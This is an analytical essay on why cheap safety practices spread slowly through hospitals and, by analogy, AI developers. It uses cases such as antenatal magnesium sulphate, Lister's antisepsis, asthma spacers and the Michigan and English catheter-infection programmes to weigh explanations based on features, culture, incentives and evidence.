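# Why low-cost safety practices fail or succeed in spreading through expert organizations

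## Low-cost safety practices and what it takes for one to spread

A low-cost safety practice is one that takes little money, equipment or computing relative to the harm it can prevent. Hospitals have many of them. Some come into general use within months, while others stay in partial use for decades among trained people who know and accept the evidence. Hand washing, which Oliver Wendell Holmes urged on Boston's doctors in 1843, is the best-known example of slow adoption. Researchers in medicine have several competing explanations for why some practices spread faster than others. The same question now arises for companies that build artificial intelligence (AI), which also have some low-cost safety methods.

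Magnesium sulphate is a recent and unusually well-documented medical example. Maternity staff give this drug to women who are about to deliver very early, to protect the baby's brain. A review pooling five randomized trials confirmed the benefit, according to *Barriers and enablers to implementing antenatal magnesium sulphate for fetal neuroprotection guidelines*. *Implementation of national guidelines on antenatal magnesium sulfate for neonatal neuroprotection* (Edwards, Sillero-Rejon and colleagues, 2025) reports that the drug cuts the risk of cerebral palsy by around 30%, or one case prevented for every 37 mothers treated before 30 weeks of pregnancy. A dose costs about £1, and each case of cerebral palsy costs society about £1 million over a lifetime.

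England's guideline body recommended the drug in 2015. *National PReCePT Programme* (Edwards, Redaniel and colleagues, 2023) reported that two years later only 64% of eligible women were getting it, with regional figures from 49% to 78%. Mothers declining the drug and medical reasons against it each accounted for only about 1% of the cases in which staff did not give it.

Implementation science is the field that studies gaps like this one. Wilson and Kislov (2022), in *Implementation Science*, define it as the study of strategies for getting evidence-based practices adopted in health care. Researchers in the field usually assume that a treatment works and test whether an effort to spread it works. Wilson and Kislov concede that the field is "not really" a science and that its name comes from a journal launched in 2006. The research behind it began earlier. In the 1930s a researcher named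 Glover found that tonsillectomy rates varied widely across England and Wales, and concluded that surgeons often operated without adequate cause. In the 1950s the sociologist James Coleman and colleagues asked doctors in Illinois about a new antibiotic and found that uptake was correlated with the doctors' professional friendships. Their study brought research on how new ideas spread into medicine. From the late 1980s, health agencies began turning trial results into written guidelines, and it became clear that guidelines alone were unlikely to change what doctors did.

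### The stages between a finding and a fall in harm

"Spread" can mean several things, and a practice can do well on one and badly on the next:

- Awareness: the people who would carry out the practice know about it.
- Adoption: an organization decides to use it.
- Compliance: the share of occasions calling for the practice on which staff actually carry it out.
- Fidelity: how closely they keep to the form that worked in the trials.
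- Lasting use: whether the practice survives once the launch is over and the money for it has gone.
- Effect on harm: how much harm the practice prevents when people use it properly.

Most of these match the outcomes that Enola Proctor and colleagues proposed in 2011 and that *Ten years of implementation outcomes research* restates. Their term "penetration", the number of people who receive a practice divided by the number eligible, is close to compliance as used here. Scott and Glasziou (2012), in *Improving effectiveness of clinical medicine*, divide the process more finely, into a "leaky pipe" of seven steps from a doctor hearing of the research to a patient keeping to the treatment. They also separate knowing about a finding from accepting that it should change one's practice, which matters for any explanation based on doubt.

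The step at which clinical guidelines lose the most doctors depends on the type of recommendation. In *Patterns of 'leakage' in the utilisation of clinical guidelines*, Mickan, Burls and Glasziou (2011) collected 11 studies covering 29 recommendations and found losses at every step from awareness to agreement, adoption and adherence. Median adherence was 34%. For drug recommendations, the largest loss came after adoption, when doctors who had taken up a recommendation did not keep to it. For recommendations about the general management of a condition, the largest loss came between awareness and agreement. Scott and Glasziou point out that the figures rest on self-reports by doctors and patients, so true adherence may well be lower.

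Because each stage acts only on what the one before it let through, the losses multiply. Take some invented numbers. Suppose 90% of organizations adopt a practice, their staff comply on 60% of the occasions that call for it, and the practice prevents 30% of the harm when used. The share of all such harm prevented is then

0.90 × 0.60 × 0.30 = 0.162,

or about 16%. Persuading the last 10% of organizations to adopt would raise this only to 18%. Raising compliance from 60% to 90% in the organizations that have already adopted would raise it to 24%. A hospital can adopt the surgical checklist, a set of safety checks that an operating team reads aloud, in an afternoon, and a count of adopting hospitals would then look excellent while most of the possible benefit was still missing. Poor fidelity takes a further cut. If a third of the recorded uses were so careless as to do nothing, the 16% would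 fall to about 11%.

This calculation assumes that the occasions when people skip a step are no more dangerous than the rest. If staff skip it mainly in emergencies, and emergencies carry the most risk, the practice prevents less harm than calculated. Under the same assumption, magnesium sulphate was preventing about 19% of cerebral palsy among eligible babies in 2017 (0.64 × 0.30), when it could have prevented up to 30%.

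### Price and workflow cost

The drug cost £1 a dose, so price cannot have held it back. But a practice also requires extra steps, coordination and attention from the people who carry it out. An average English maternity unit in the 2023 evaluation had about three eligible births a month. Each time, someone had to recognize that a very early birth was coming, remember a treatment the unit seldom used, and start it in time.

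The recorded reasons for missed doses are consistent with this. In the year before England began a national programme to raise use of the drug, staff gave "delivery imminent" as the reason in 62% of the cases where the mother went untreated, and in another 16% nobody had offered the drug. Edwards and colleagues' 2025 follow-up found that the share of all eligible births with "delivery imminent" on record fell from around 15% in 2017 to around 10% in 2022. Some of that fall may be due to a change in record-keeping, but it suggests that whether there was time to give the drug depended partly on how quickly the unit acted.

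The cost of the national programme gives a rough price for dealing with workflow. The programme supplied each unit with training materials, regional coaching and up to 90 paid hours for a midwife to lead the change, at an average of £6,044 per unit, or £267 for every eligible baby. The first evaluation credited it with raising use by 6.3 percentage points, so each additional mother treated that year cost roughly £4,000, thousands of times the price of the drug. This was still good value, given what cerebral palsy costs. The evaluators estimated an over 95% chance that the programme was cost-effective, and an 89% chance over four years.

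The raw figures overstate the programme's effect. Use in England rose from 65.8% in 2017 to 85.5% in 2022, and the follow-up attributes 5.8 points to the programme. Over the same years, use rose from 62.3% to 81.4% in Scotland and from 61.6% to 86.6% in Wales, which had their own initiatives but not the programme. A study has to subtract the background trend, meaning improvement that was happening anyway, before crediting any particular effort. Many success stories about safety practices come from before-and-after comparisons that do not make this adjustment.

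### The 17-year figure

The often-cited figure of 17 years for research to reach practice supports much weaker conclusions than people draw from it, because of how it was derived. It goes back to *Managing Clinical Knowledge for Health Care Improvement* (Balas and Boren, 2000).

Balas and Boren looked at nine medical procedures, including flu vaccination, mammography and eye examinations for diabetics. For each, they found a landmark trial and a later figure for the share of eligible patients getting the procedure. They assumed that use was zero when the trial came out and divided the later figure by the years elapsed. The average increase was 3.2 percentage points a year, and at that rate a procedure would take 15.6 years to reach 50% of eligible patients. They subtracted 6.3 years, their minimum estimate of the time evidence takes to get into reviews, papers and textbooks, which left 9.3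 years for the remaining step into practice. They then added the delays that other studies had measured for earlier steps, such as publication, for a total of 17 years.

So the endpoint is half of eligible patients, and Balas and Boren doubted that this was an acceptable threshold for success. Procedures also vary widely around the average. Repeating the division for each one, using the dates of the sources they cite, gives about 8 years to reach 50% for cholesterol screening and about 45 years for clot-dissolving drugs after a heart attack. Use of magnesium sulphate rose from about 20% of eligible mothers in England in 2014 to 85.5% in 2022, roughly 8 points a year. The trials came earlier, so counting from them would give a slower rate.

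Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011), in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, reviewed 23 papers that quantified delays in medical research and found few they could compare. The papers measured delays between different events, and only one used an endpoint of use in practice. Three papers reached a figure of 17 years by measuring different things. Balas and Boren added up the delays in a chain of steps, another paper traced advances in newborn care back through four generations of citations, and the third followed drugs from discovery to market. Morris and colleagues also noticed that one of the delays in Balas and Boren's chain came from a study that gave a range of 6 to 13 years. Using the top of that range raises the total from 17 years to 23.

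Even so, the figure kept spreading. The influential American report *Crossing the Quality Chasm* (2001) repeated it as "about 15 to 20 years". *Does the “17-year gap” tell the right story about implementation science?* (Thomson, Zimmermann and Montesanti, 2025) reports 2,237 citations of Balas and Boren by April 2025. Of 135 recent papers that cited it, 77 did so for the 17-year gap. The starting point has also changed. *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application* counts the 17 years from the beginning of research, but Balas and Boren started from a finished paper on its way to a journal.

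Long delays are still common. A newer estimate by Khan and colleagues, summarized in *So what?*, puts the average delay for five cancer-control practices at 15 years, ranging from 13 for doctors' advice to quit smoking to 21 for mammography. An average doesn't help explain why one practice takes 8 years and another 45. It also rests on the assumption that sooner is always better, which Thomson and colleagues reject. They give the example of ivermectin, an unproven COVID-19 treatment that some doctors adopted before there was mature evidence on it.

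### Alignment techniques and the alignment tax

The AI counterpart of a clinical safety practice is an alignment technique, a method for making an AI model behave as its developers and users intend. The alignment tax is the performance, computing power, time or money a developer gives up by using one.

Suppose a company trains its chatbot to refuse requests for help making weapons. The extra training adds 2% to the computing bill, and the chatbot also starts refusing a few harmless chemistry questions. The added expense and the lost answers are the technique's tax. If customers and accountants hardly notice either, the technique is low-tax.

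Evidence from medicine gives some reason to doubt that every frontier developer, meaning every company that trains the most capable general-purpose models, will use all the low-tax techniques available. A low-tax technique can still add a lot of work. In the example, somebody has to write the training cases, rerun the tests whenever the model changes, and hold up a release if the refusals have stopped working. Actual use is again adoption multiplied by compliance, since a company can announce a technique (adoption) but apply it to only some of its models or training runs (compliance).

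Experts also report this gap in AI. More than 100 researchers, officials and company staff from 13 countries contributed to a consensus on AI safety research priorities from a meeting in Singapore in May 2026. They wrote that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives and accountability to make developers adopt the best practices. For AI-generated sexual images of children and of non-consenting adults, they judged the science comparatively mature and said the main obstacles to protection are gaps in standardization and adoption, and safeguards that users can easily remove. These are informed judgements, some of them from the developers' own employees, but the contributors gave no count of preventable incidents. The consensus is evidence that specialists see unused remedies in AI much as they do in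 medicine, but it does not settle why the remedies go unused.

There are four competing explanations for why some low-cost safety practices spread and others don't. The first is that the practice's own features determine the outcome, so it spreads if it is simple, fits existing work and shows people results, and stalls otherwise. The second is that the organization and its professional culture matter most, including who leads, what colleagues regard as normal, and whether junior staff can correct senior staff. The third is that incentives decide, so people neglect a practice when the burden falls on them and the benefit goes to others. The fourth is that slow uptake is often justified, because the evidence was weaker than advocates believed or did not fit the case at hand.

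## The view that the practice's own features decide

Nineteenth-century surgeons adopted ether within months but took a generation to adopt antiseptics. The people, hospitals and fees were much the same in both cases, which suggests that the practices themselves explain the difference in speed.

### Ether and antisepsis

The surgeon Atul Gawande tells the two stories side by side in *Slow Ideas* (2013). On 16 October 1846 a dentist, William Morton, gave ether to a patient at Massachusetts General Hospital during an operation on a jaw tumour. A Boston journal reported the operation on 18 November. By mid-December surgeons in Paris and London were using ether, and by the following June so were surgeons in most regions of the world. Within seven years virtually every hospital in America and Britain had adopted it.

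Infection caused more deaths, killing up to half of the patients who had major operations. In 1867 the surgeon Joseph Lister published reports in *The Lancet* on using carbolic acid to kill germs on hands, instruments and wounds. Two decades later, a trainee at the same Massachusetts hospital found that hand washing was still perfunctory. Surgeons there soaked their instruments in carbolic acid but still operated in coats stiff with old blood. Lister's recommendations took about a generation to become routine.

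Gawande rejects the obvious explanations. Surgeons stood to gain financially from both practices, since a lower death rate would attract paying patients just as painless surgery did. Both ideas sounded absurd at first. Complexity doesn't explain the difference either. Early inhalers needed constant tinkering, and a wrong dose of chloroform, the main alternative to ether, could kill. Surgeons persisted anyway and eventually created a new specialty to handle the problem.

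Two differences remain. First, pain was visible and ether stopped it at once, whereas germs were invisible and infection set in well after the operation. Second, ether made the surgeon's job easier. Before 1846, attendants held down a screaming patient while the surgeon cut as fast as possible. Lister's method put the surgeon in a mist of carbolic acid, which burned the hands even when dilute. Both practices required major changes to how surgeons worked, but surgeons who used ether benefited within minutes.

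The surgeons' burned hands also fit the incentive explanation, because surgeons bore the burden and patients got the benefit. Gawande's argument rules out only financial incentives.

### Rogers's five attributes

The general form of the argument comes from Everett Rogers, a sociologist who started with how farmers take up new methods and set out a theory in a 1962 book. Rose, Spitzer and Ellen (2025), in *Israel should build capacity in implementation science*, still call it the preeminent theory of how new practices spread. Rogers's theory also covers the people and organizations involved, so anyone who holds that features decide is taking one part of it and giving that part most of the weight. It has five attributes:

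- Relative advantage is how much better the practice is than what people already do. Rose and colleagues give the example of penicillin, which was so far ahead of earlier treatments that quick uptake was to be expected.
- Compatibility is how well the practice fits people's values, needs and ways of working. Dutch health workers told Oude Lansink, Vervloet and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers and facilitators for the implementation of medication safety recommendations*, that adding a protective medicine to a prescription was easy to keep up because their software could prompt them to do it. A laxative for a patient on opioid painkillers is one such medicine.
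- Complexity is how hard the practice is to understand and carry out. A rule against giving the diabetes drug glibenclamide to anyone aged 75 or over requires one fact about the patient. Judging whether an elderly patient can safely take a drug that raises the risk of falls requires many.
- Trialability is whether people can test the practice on a small scale first. A surgeon could try ether on a single patient.
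- Observability is whether people can see the benefit. In north India, Gawande met a skilled nurse who had wrapped a newborn separately from its mother in a freezing room. Holding small or premature babies against the mother's skin cuts their death rate by a third and costs nothing, and the nurse had learned this in a class. But a baby who is slightly too cold just looks sleepy, and any illness would begin after the family had gone home.

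In *Diffusion of Innovations in Service Organizations*, a review for Britain's health department, Greenhalgh, Robert and colleagues (2004) concluded that a practice's attributes, as potential users perceive them, explain much of the variation in how fast new practices spread. Compatibility, simplicity, trialability and observability had what they call strong direct evidence, meaning consistent results from at least two high-quality studies in health services. They also found that people who see no advantage in a practice generally don't consider it further, though an advantage alone does not guarantee that it spreads.

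Magnesium sulphate is an excellent drug, but it has low observability. An average English maternity unit that treated every eligible mother would prevent only about one case of cerebral palsy a year, and its staff would never know which child they had helped.

### Comparing recommendations in the Netherlands

A fair test of the view needs many practices in one health system, some that spread and some that did not. Oude Lansink and colleagues come close to this. They chose 17 Dutch recommendations for preventing harm from medicines, most dating from 2008. Using published research and their own knowledge, they judged seven to be well or moderately implemented and ten poorly. Thirty people, including pharmacists, general practitioners, nurses and patient representatives, then discussed in five focus groups what had helped or hindered each one.

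The researchers reported percentages. With so few recommendations, counts are easier to read:

| Factor | Helped, of 7 better implemented | Helped, of 10 poorly implemented | Hindered, of 7 better implemented | Hindered, of 10 poorly implemented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level of complexity | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Fit with existing routine | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Relative advantage | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Scientific evidence | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
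| Software prompts | 4 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Local collaboration | 6 | 4 | 2 | 7 |
| Exchange of information | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The results for complexity match what Rogers would expect, and so, more weakly, do those for fit and relative advantage. Trialability and observability are not among the factors that came up most often. Local collaboration matters about as much as complexity, but it is a feature of an area's clinics and pharmacies, so it supports the organizational explanation at least as much as this one. The row for scientific evidence fits the idea that doctors hold back when the evidence is weak. Poor exchange of information hindered about half the recommendations in each group, so it can't explain the difference between them.

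The bigger weakness is that the participants already knew how well each recommendation had done when they discussed the reasons. The researchers told them at the start of each round, and everyone agreed. People explaining a known failure tend to recall whatever was difficult about it. The groups were also smaller than planned (the researchers had wanted 50 people), and pharmacists were over-represented.

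### One device in nine emergency departments

A spacer is a tube that attaches to an asthma inhaler and holds the puff of medicine while a child breathes it in. For mild and moderate attacks, it works at least as well as a nebulizer, a machine that turns the drug into a mist. In *Barriers and supports to implementation of MDI/spacer use*, Scott, Osmond and colleagues (2009) examined why many Canadian children's emergency departments still relied on nebulizers more than a decade after researchers had established this. They compared three departments that used spacers routinely, two that were switching and four that had not started. They spoke to 150 doctors, nurses and respiratory therapists in 21 focus groups and 16 individual interviews.

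Many of the complaints were about the spacers themselves. Staff thought they cost more and took more of a nurse's time. At all nine sites, staff expected parents to object, since many families had already used an inhaler at home before coming in. But the early adopters had met many of the same obstacles. They had put resources into overcoming them, by training staff and providing teaching materials for families, and usually had a respected clinician who argued for the change. Nobody had yet done this successfully in the departments that had not started using spacers.

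Obstacles that early and late departments shared cannot explain why some switched and others didn't, so the study counts against features as an explanation of differences between hospitals. Those obstacles could still explain why spacers spread more slowly across Canada than some easier practice. The study provides little evidence about such differences between practices, where the view is strongest.

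Staff at different sites saw even the shared obstacles differently. At one early site, they had come to believe that the spacer took no longer than the nebulizer. Nebulizer mist can spread infection, and at least two sites said the 2003 outbreak of SARS, a dangerous respiratory virus, had contributed to their switch. The outbreak made the spacer's advantage much easier to see, though the device itself had not changed. Scott and colleagues warn that all these accounts are retrospective, and that staff who had switched may have played down the trouble the change caused them.

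### Do the attributes belong to the practice?

Greenhalgh and colleagues turn this kind of observation into a general objection. They argue that the attributes are "neither stable features of the innovation nor sure determinants" of whether people adopt it, and that the rate of adoption depends on how the practice, the people and the setting interact. Their full report cites studies in which even the best-established attributes made no difference.

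One of the Dutch recommendations is that patients at risk of stomach bleeding should get a protective drug along with certain painkillers. Where pharmacists and doctors have made an agreement about it, a pharmacist may add the drug without asking. Otherwise, somebody has to contact the prescriber first. So how simple the recommendation is to follow depends on an arrangement between organizations, and it can differ from one town to the next.

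Greer (1977) raised an older form of the objection in *Advances in the Study of Diffusion of Innovation in Health Care Organizations*, complaining that the field's one well-developed theory was about individuals and that theories about organizations were inconclusive. Greenhalgh and colleagues likewise warn against applying results about simple products, which one person can adopt by imitation, to practices that change how a whole department works. A single surgeon could adopt ether, but adopting the spacer required the department to buy the devices, decide who would clean them and retrain the nurses.

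Oral rehydration does not fit easily with Gawande's own explanation. The treatment is a drink of sugar, salt and water for people with cholera and other severe diarrhoea. In a 1968 trial in Dhaka, none of the 29 patients died. In a refugee camp in 1971, the death rate was 3.6%, against the usual 30%. Like ether, the treatment was a cheap fix for a visible and terrifying problem, yet a decade later it had hardly spread. Gawande attributes this to other features of the treatment. Giving a vomiting child more to drink seems to make things worse, the proportions have to be right, and the child must go on drinking for days.

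BRAC, a Bangladeshi charity, sent workers door to door to promote oral rehydration solution and, together with the government, eventually reached 12 million families. Three decades later, surveys found that almost 90% of Bangladeshi children with severe diarrhoea were getting the solution, compared with a third of children across the developing world. Countries that tried to promote it from a distance had almost entirely failed. The treatment was the same everywhere, so its chemistry cannot explain the gap.

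A defender of the view can reply that BRAC succeeded by changing the practice's features. Its staff simplified the recipe by replacing measuring spoons with a fistful of sugar and a three-finger pinch of salt. They had mothers mix the drink themselves, and they treated sick children in the village so that neighbours could watch them recover. This reply seems right, and it makes features more useful to anyone trying to spread a practice. But it also means that the features people respond to depend partly on how much work an organization puts into the practice.

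### What historians make of the antisepsis story

Historians doubt both assumptions behind Gawande's comparison: that Lister had a proven method in 1867 and that surgeons were slow to accept it. *Statistics and the British controversy about the effects of Joseph Lister's system* (Tröhler, 2014) examines the evidence surgeons had at the time. Lister's first paper described eleven patients with open fractures, two of whom died. He gave no statistics until 1870, when he reported that 16 of 35 amputation patients had died before he introduced antisepsis and 6 of 40 afterwards.

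That drop, from 46% to 15%, is too big to put down to chance. But comparing it with earlier years is difficult, because death rates at Lister's hospital in Glasgow rose and fell with epidemics. Between 1861 and 1864, death rates after arm amputations ranged from 12% to 50%. Lister gave no figures for 1865, when the hospital-wide rate was only 9%, and said the records were imperfect. In his favour, the hospital-wide rate rose after 1866 while the rate on his own wards fell. But surgeons elsewhere were reporting good results from plain cleanliness, which was less trouble. One of them, Lawson Tait, published a series of 100 operations to remove ovarian growths, performed without Lister's precautions, in which only three patients died.

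*The Lancet* repeatedly suggested setting aside a hospital ward for a proper comparison, but apparently nobody did. According to McGill University's *No time for statistics*, Lister kept to case histories and laboratory results when colleagues pressed him for numbers.

Observability and doubt about the evidence are hard to tell apart here. Lister performed only three arm amputations in 1867, and all three patients lived. At his earlier death rate of 46% for amputations in general, three patients in a row would survive by chance about one time in six. A surgeon who tried carbolic acid on a few patients would therefore have learned very little, while a surgeon who tried ether knew the result before the operation was over. Supporters of the view would call this low observability, but it also gave a careful surgeon in 1870 good reason to wait.

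Lister's method also changed as it spread. Worboys (2013), in *Joseph Lister and the performance of antiseptic surgery*, argues that critics had very good reasons for their objections given the surgical knowledge of the time, and that many surgeons adopted only the parts they liked. Critics took Lister's constant revisions as a sign that the earlier versions had been defective. Worboys sides with Lister's supporters, who saw them as improvements. Because of these changes, there was no single practice to track from 1867, so "a generation" is a less precise measurement for antisepsis than "seven years" is for ether.

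Differences between countries are the hardest for this view to explain. *Farmer to industrialist* says that the German-speaking countries accepted antisepsis rapidly and emphatically. A writer quoted in *Abstracts and Gleanings* reported that German surgeons unanimously favoured it, but that he had found it unknown at two Paris hospitals when he visited in 1875. Cross writes in *Early Medical Teaching in Bristol* that some surgeons in England used the method that year, but few used it thoroughly. An anonymous writer recalls in *Lord Lister* (1918) that he spent seven years at one of London's largest hospitals, beginning in the early 1870s, and never heard the method mentioned in a surgical lecture.

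Carbolic acid burned surgeons' hands and germs were invisible in Germany as well as in Britain. Tröhler suggests that German and Swiss surgeons took up ideas from the laboratory more easily than the British did. Gawande, too, traces the eventual change to Germans who began to think of the surgeon as a scientist and exchanged their black coats for white ones. Rogers's theory can count this as compatibility, but whether a practice is compatible with surgeons' idea of their profession depends largely on the profession, which is also what the cultural explanation claims.

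### Prediction or description

The attributes predict spread only if someone can score a practice before knowing how it turned out. Gawande chose two practices with known histories, and people in both the Dutch and the Canadian studies were explaining outcomes they already knew. There is also no agreed way to weigh the attributes. A practice that scores well on all five should spread more readily than one that scores badly on all five, but most have mixed scores. Oral rehydration was cheap and dealt with an obvious problem, but it was fiddly and went against instinct, so someone scoring it in 1971 could have defended a forecast that it would spread or that it wouldn't.

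Greenhalgh's group has described the predictive value of a practice's attributes in different ways. Its review, in a passage reproduced in *RAMESES publication standards*, states that the attributes "predict (but do not guarantee)" adoption. *Introduction of shared electronic records*, a later study using the same model, treats complex changes to health services as inherently unpredictable and aims only to interpret them. The two positions are compatible if the attributes predict adoption better for simple practices that one person can take up than for those that need several professions to cooperate. The evidence above mostly fits that reading, though none of it comes from testing a prediction made in advance.

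### What the view predicts for AI developers

For AI developers, the main prediction is that techniques that visibly improve the product will spread first. One example is training on human preferences, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model towards the ones they prefer. Customers notice the difference straight away. A technique whose only benefit is preventing a rare failure should be among the last to spread, even if it costs almost nothing to run, because the engineers who carry it out would see extra steps and no result. Techniques that one team can try on a small model should also spread more easily than those that need several teams to change how they work.

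The view also implies that frontier developers should adopt techniques in roughly the same order, because they have broadly the same ones to choose from. A technique that stalls at one company should stall at most of the others. If some developers instead adopt a burdensome technique with no visible benefit years before their competitors, as German surgeons did with antisepsis, the explanation must lie mainly in the companies or the pressures on them.

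## The view that organization and professional culture decide

If organization and culture decide whether a practice spreads, the same practice should spread well in some organizations and badly in others. Two large programmes against catheter infections, one begun in Michigan in 2003 and the other in England in 2009, come close to testing this because they promoted nearly the same precautions.

A central venous catheter is a narrow tube that doctors insert into a large vein, with its tip near the heart, to give drugs and fluids. It can also let bacteria straight into the blood. In *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU*, Pronovost, Needham and colleagues (2006) estimated that these catheters caused 80,000 bloodstream infections and up to 28,000 deaths a year in American intensive care units.

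### The Michigan Keystone project

The Michigan programme, called Keystone, asked doctors to do five things: wash their hands, use full-barrier precautions such as a gown and a large sterile drape, clean the patient's skin with the antiseptic chlorhexidine, avoid the vein in the groin where possible, and remove catheters that patients no longer needed. These steps required no expensive technology or extra staff, although a federal agency and the state hospital association paid to run the programme.

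Each intensive care unit named at least one doctor and one nurse as team leaders. The leaders learned the methods through conference calls every other week, coaching and statewide meetings, and then taught their colleagues. Units put everything needed for an insertion on one cart and wrote the precautions into a checklist. A nurse watched each insertion and had the authority to stop a doctor who skipped a step, except in an emergency. The units also ran a broader programme to improve their safety culture, in which staff looked for hazards and worked with a senior hospital executive to fix them.

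Of the 108 units that agreed to take part, 103 reported data, and the participating units held 85% of Michigan's intensive care beds. The mean infection rate fell from 7.7 per 1,000 catheter-days to 1.4 after 16 to 18 months. (A catheter-day is one patient with a catheter for one day.) The median fell from 2.7 to zero within three months. A few units with very high rates evidently pulled up the starting mean, so the drop in the mean overstates the typical unit's improvement. Pronovost and colleagues estimated a 66% reduction using a statistical model that adjusted for hospital size and type. *Sustaining reductions in catheter related bloodstream infections in Michigan intensive care units* (Pronovost, Goeschel and Colantuoni, 2010) reported that the lower rates persisted for another 18 months.

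### Six proposed mechanisms

Journalists often credited the checklist for the Michigan programme's success. *Explaining Michigan* (Dixon-Woods, Bosk and colleagues, 2011) called this a myth, because the checklist was only one part of a complex social programme. It proposed six social mechanisms to explain the success instead.

Peer pressure explains why so many units joined. An invitation in the hospital association's newsletter brought in 40 units. Others heard about the project and asked to take part, and eventually staying out may no longer have been a real option. Organizations that do the same work under the same regulators tend to copy one another, which sociologists call isomorphic pressure.

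Once they had joined, the units formed a dense network whose members met often enough to care about keeping one another's respect. Hundreds of people took part in weekly calls at the start, and as many as 500 attended residential workshops every six months, which had a cocktail hour and T-shirts listing all the hospitals. Teams increasingly ran these meetings themselves and talked openly about their problems, including colleagues who refused to follow the rules.

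The programme also recast infections as a social problem that people could solve. Many intensive care staff had thought they were an unavoidable part of the work. Project leaders told the story of Josie King, an 18-month-old who died after a series of hospital errors that began with a catheter infection. They also showed how widely infection rates varied between units, which suggested that units with high rates could lower them.

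Several practical measures also changed the culture. The cart saved time and showed staff that the hospital would put money and effort into preventing infections. Units wrote their own versions of the checklist, which had to keep the main principles, and probably felt more committed to it as a result. The checklist also gave nurses the new role of watching doctors work and recording what they did.

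Infection data was a form of discipline. Each hospital could compare its rate with those of the others in the group, and many teams posted their figures on the unit's noticeboard. The project leaders did not publish any hospital's rate because they thought this would violate the teams' trust.

Finally, the leaders made limited use of sanctions. If a unit failed to send its data, they contacted the hospital's chief executive. If the data still didn't arrive, they asked the unit to withdraw, though no hospital withdrew.

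This account is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Nobody had observed the units while the project was running. Dixon-Woods and two other social scientists inferred the explanation afterwards from the protocol, general theory and the recollections of two project leaders, who were also co-authors. They already knew that the project had succeeded, and they could not tell which of the six mechanisms mattered most.

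They did draw a testable warning from it. They argued that copying the checklist without the social process would not work, and compared a hospital system that did so to islanders who, in a story told by the physicist Richard Feynman, built wooden headphones and lit fires along a runway in the hope that cargo planes would land.

### Matching Michigan

England's programme, Matching Michigan, ran from April 2009 to March 2011 in more than 200 intensive care units, including 96% of the country's adult units. It aimed to reduce infections to the rate in Michigan, and by that measure it succeeded. The final rate in adult units was 1.48 infections per 1,000 catheter-days.

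But the units joined in four successive groups, so the evaluators could track units that had not started yet, and those units were improving just as fast. The first group began with a mean rate of 3.7, and each later group began at about the level the previous group had reached after its training. Infections that patients had acquired outside intensive care, which the programme did not target, fell at the same rate. Although infections fell by 60%, the evaluators could not show that the programme had added anything to the background trend.

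The two programmes looked similar on a list of components. They were organized quite differently:

| | Keystone | Matching Michigan |
|---|---|---|
| Led by | A prestigious university and the state hospital association | A government agency |
| Meetings | Workshops of up to two days, every six months | Two training events of up to a day each |
| Calls between units | Throughout the project | Dropped early because few people joined |
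| The precautions | A checklist new to the units | Mostly national policy since 2007 |
| Who counted infections | Infection-control staff independent of the unit | Each unit chose its own method |
| Mean rate at the start | 7.7 | 3.7 (first group) |
| Mean rate at the end | 1.4 | 1.48 |

Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues (2013), in *Explaining Matching Michigan*, spent about 910 hours observing 19 English units, 17 of which were in the programme, and interviewed 98 staff. In one of the 17, staff said the programme had transformed their care. In five, they said it had boosted work already under way, and in the other 11 they credited it with little or nothing.

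These categories record how much credit staff gave the programme, not how well they followed the precautions. Even in the two units outside the programme, staff knew the precautions and used them widely. Hand washing was consistently good across the units, and chlorhexidine use was routine. Staff in many of the 11 low-impact units believed, perhaps rightly in some cases, that they had already solved the problem. In one unit, someone had crossed out "Matching Michigan" on a file and written "Exceeding Michigan".

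Few units carried out the cultural half of the programme. Only three of the 17 handed out the safety survey that was meant to start a discussion among staff, and only three displayed their infection rates. Eight units understood that someone should go through the checklist during the insertion, and two of them did so consistently. In the terms used earlier, adoption was almost complete and compliance with the basic precautions was good, but fidelity to the Michigan model was poor.

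Staff gave several reasons for their lack of interest. For years the government had used compulsory reporting, inspections and targets to press hospitals to reduce infections, and many doctors saw the programme as another order from above. Some suspected that officials would use the data to shame them. The units had little contact with each other after the training, so staff in nearly all of them assumed their own way of working was typical.

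Infection data did not always have the effect the organizers expected. In the transformed unit, an unexpectedly high rate shocked staff into action. Elsewhere, doctors dismissed high rates as bad data or took low rates of doubtful accuracy as proof that nothing needed to change.

Dixon-Woods and colleagues suggest that perhaps the most important influence was whether a unit's senior doctors and nurses agreed that infections were a problem and that the programme was the right answer. In the transformed unit, a young consultant (a senior specialist) built a team of doctors and nurses who enforced the precautions, and the infection rate fell to zero. By contrast, one nurse described a situation in which one consultant championed the programme and six others refused to use it. The Canadian emergency departments that switched to spacers also usually had a respected clinician arguing for the change.

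The comparison supports part of the cultural view. Units with the same precautions, training and national health service responded very differently, and their responses varied with local leadership and history. The transformed unit is weak evidence, though, because there was only one and the researchers could not verify its infection rates. The visits also showed each unit at only one point in time, so some may have changed later.

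The comparison also seriously weakens the stronger claim that hospitals need a culture like Keystone's. English units reached nearly the same infection rate without the network, the sense of a shared movement or much of the cultural programme. Dixon-Woods and colleagues conclude that units can achieve good compliance in several ways. In England one of those ways was probably years of government pressure, which fits the incentive explanation at least as well as this one.

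### Hierarchy and speaking up

A junior doctor in one English unit described inserting catheters with gloves as the only precaution, because the consultant on duty did it that way and allowed no other method. Trainees who objected could expect a miserable day. The doctor knew the correct procedure, so a better guideline or more training would not have helped.

This unit lacked what is usually called psychological safety, a shared belief among team members that they can question a colleague or admit a mistake without being punished or humiliated. It matters for infection control because one careless person can undo everyone else's precautions, and the person who notices is often a nurse or a trainee.

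Having a nurse supervise a doctor went against the etiquette of both professions, and Keystone tried to deal with this directly. Doctors complained that they might look stupid in front of colleagues, and nurses said they didn't want doctors to get angry with them. The project leaders encouraged senior doctors to ask nurses to challenge them, and told nurses to phone the project team if a doctor insisted on going ahead. A few doctors phoned to complain that the programme was inciting the nurses to revolt. No nurse ever phoned, but some reported that threatening to do so worked very well.

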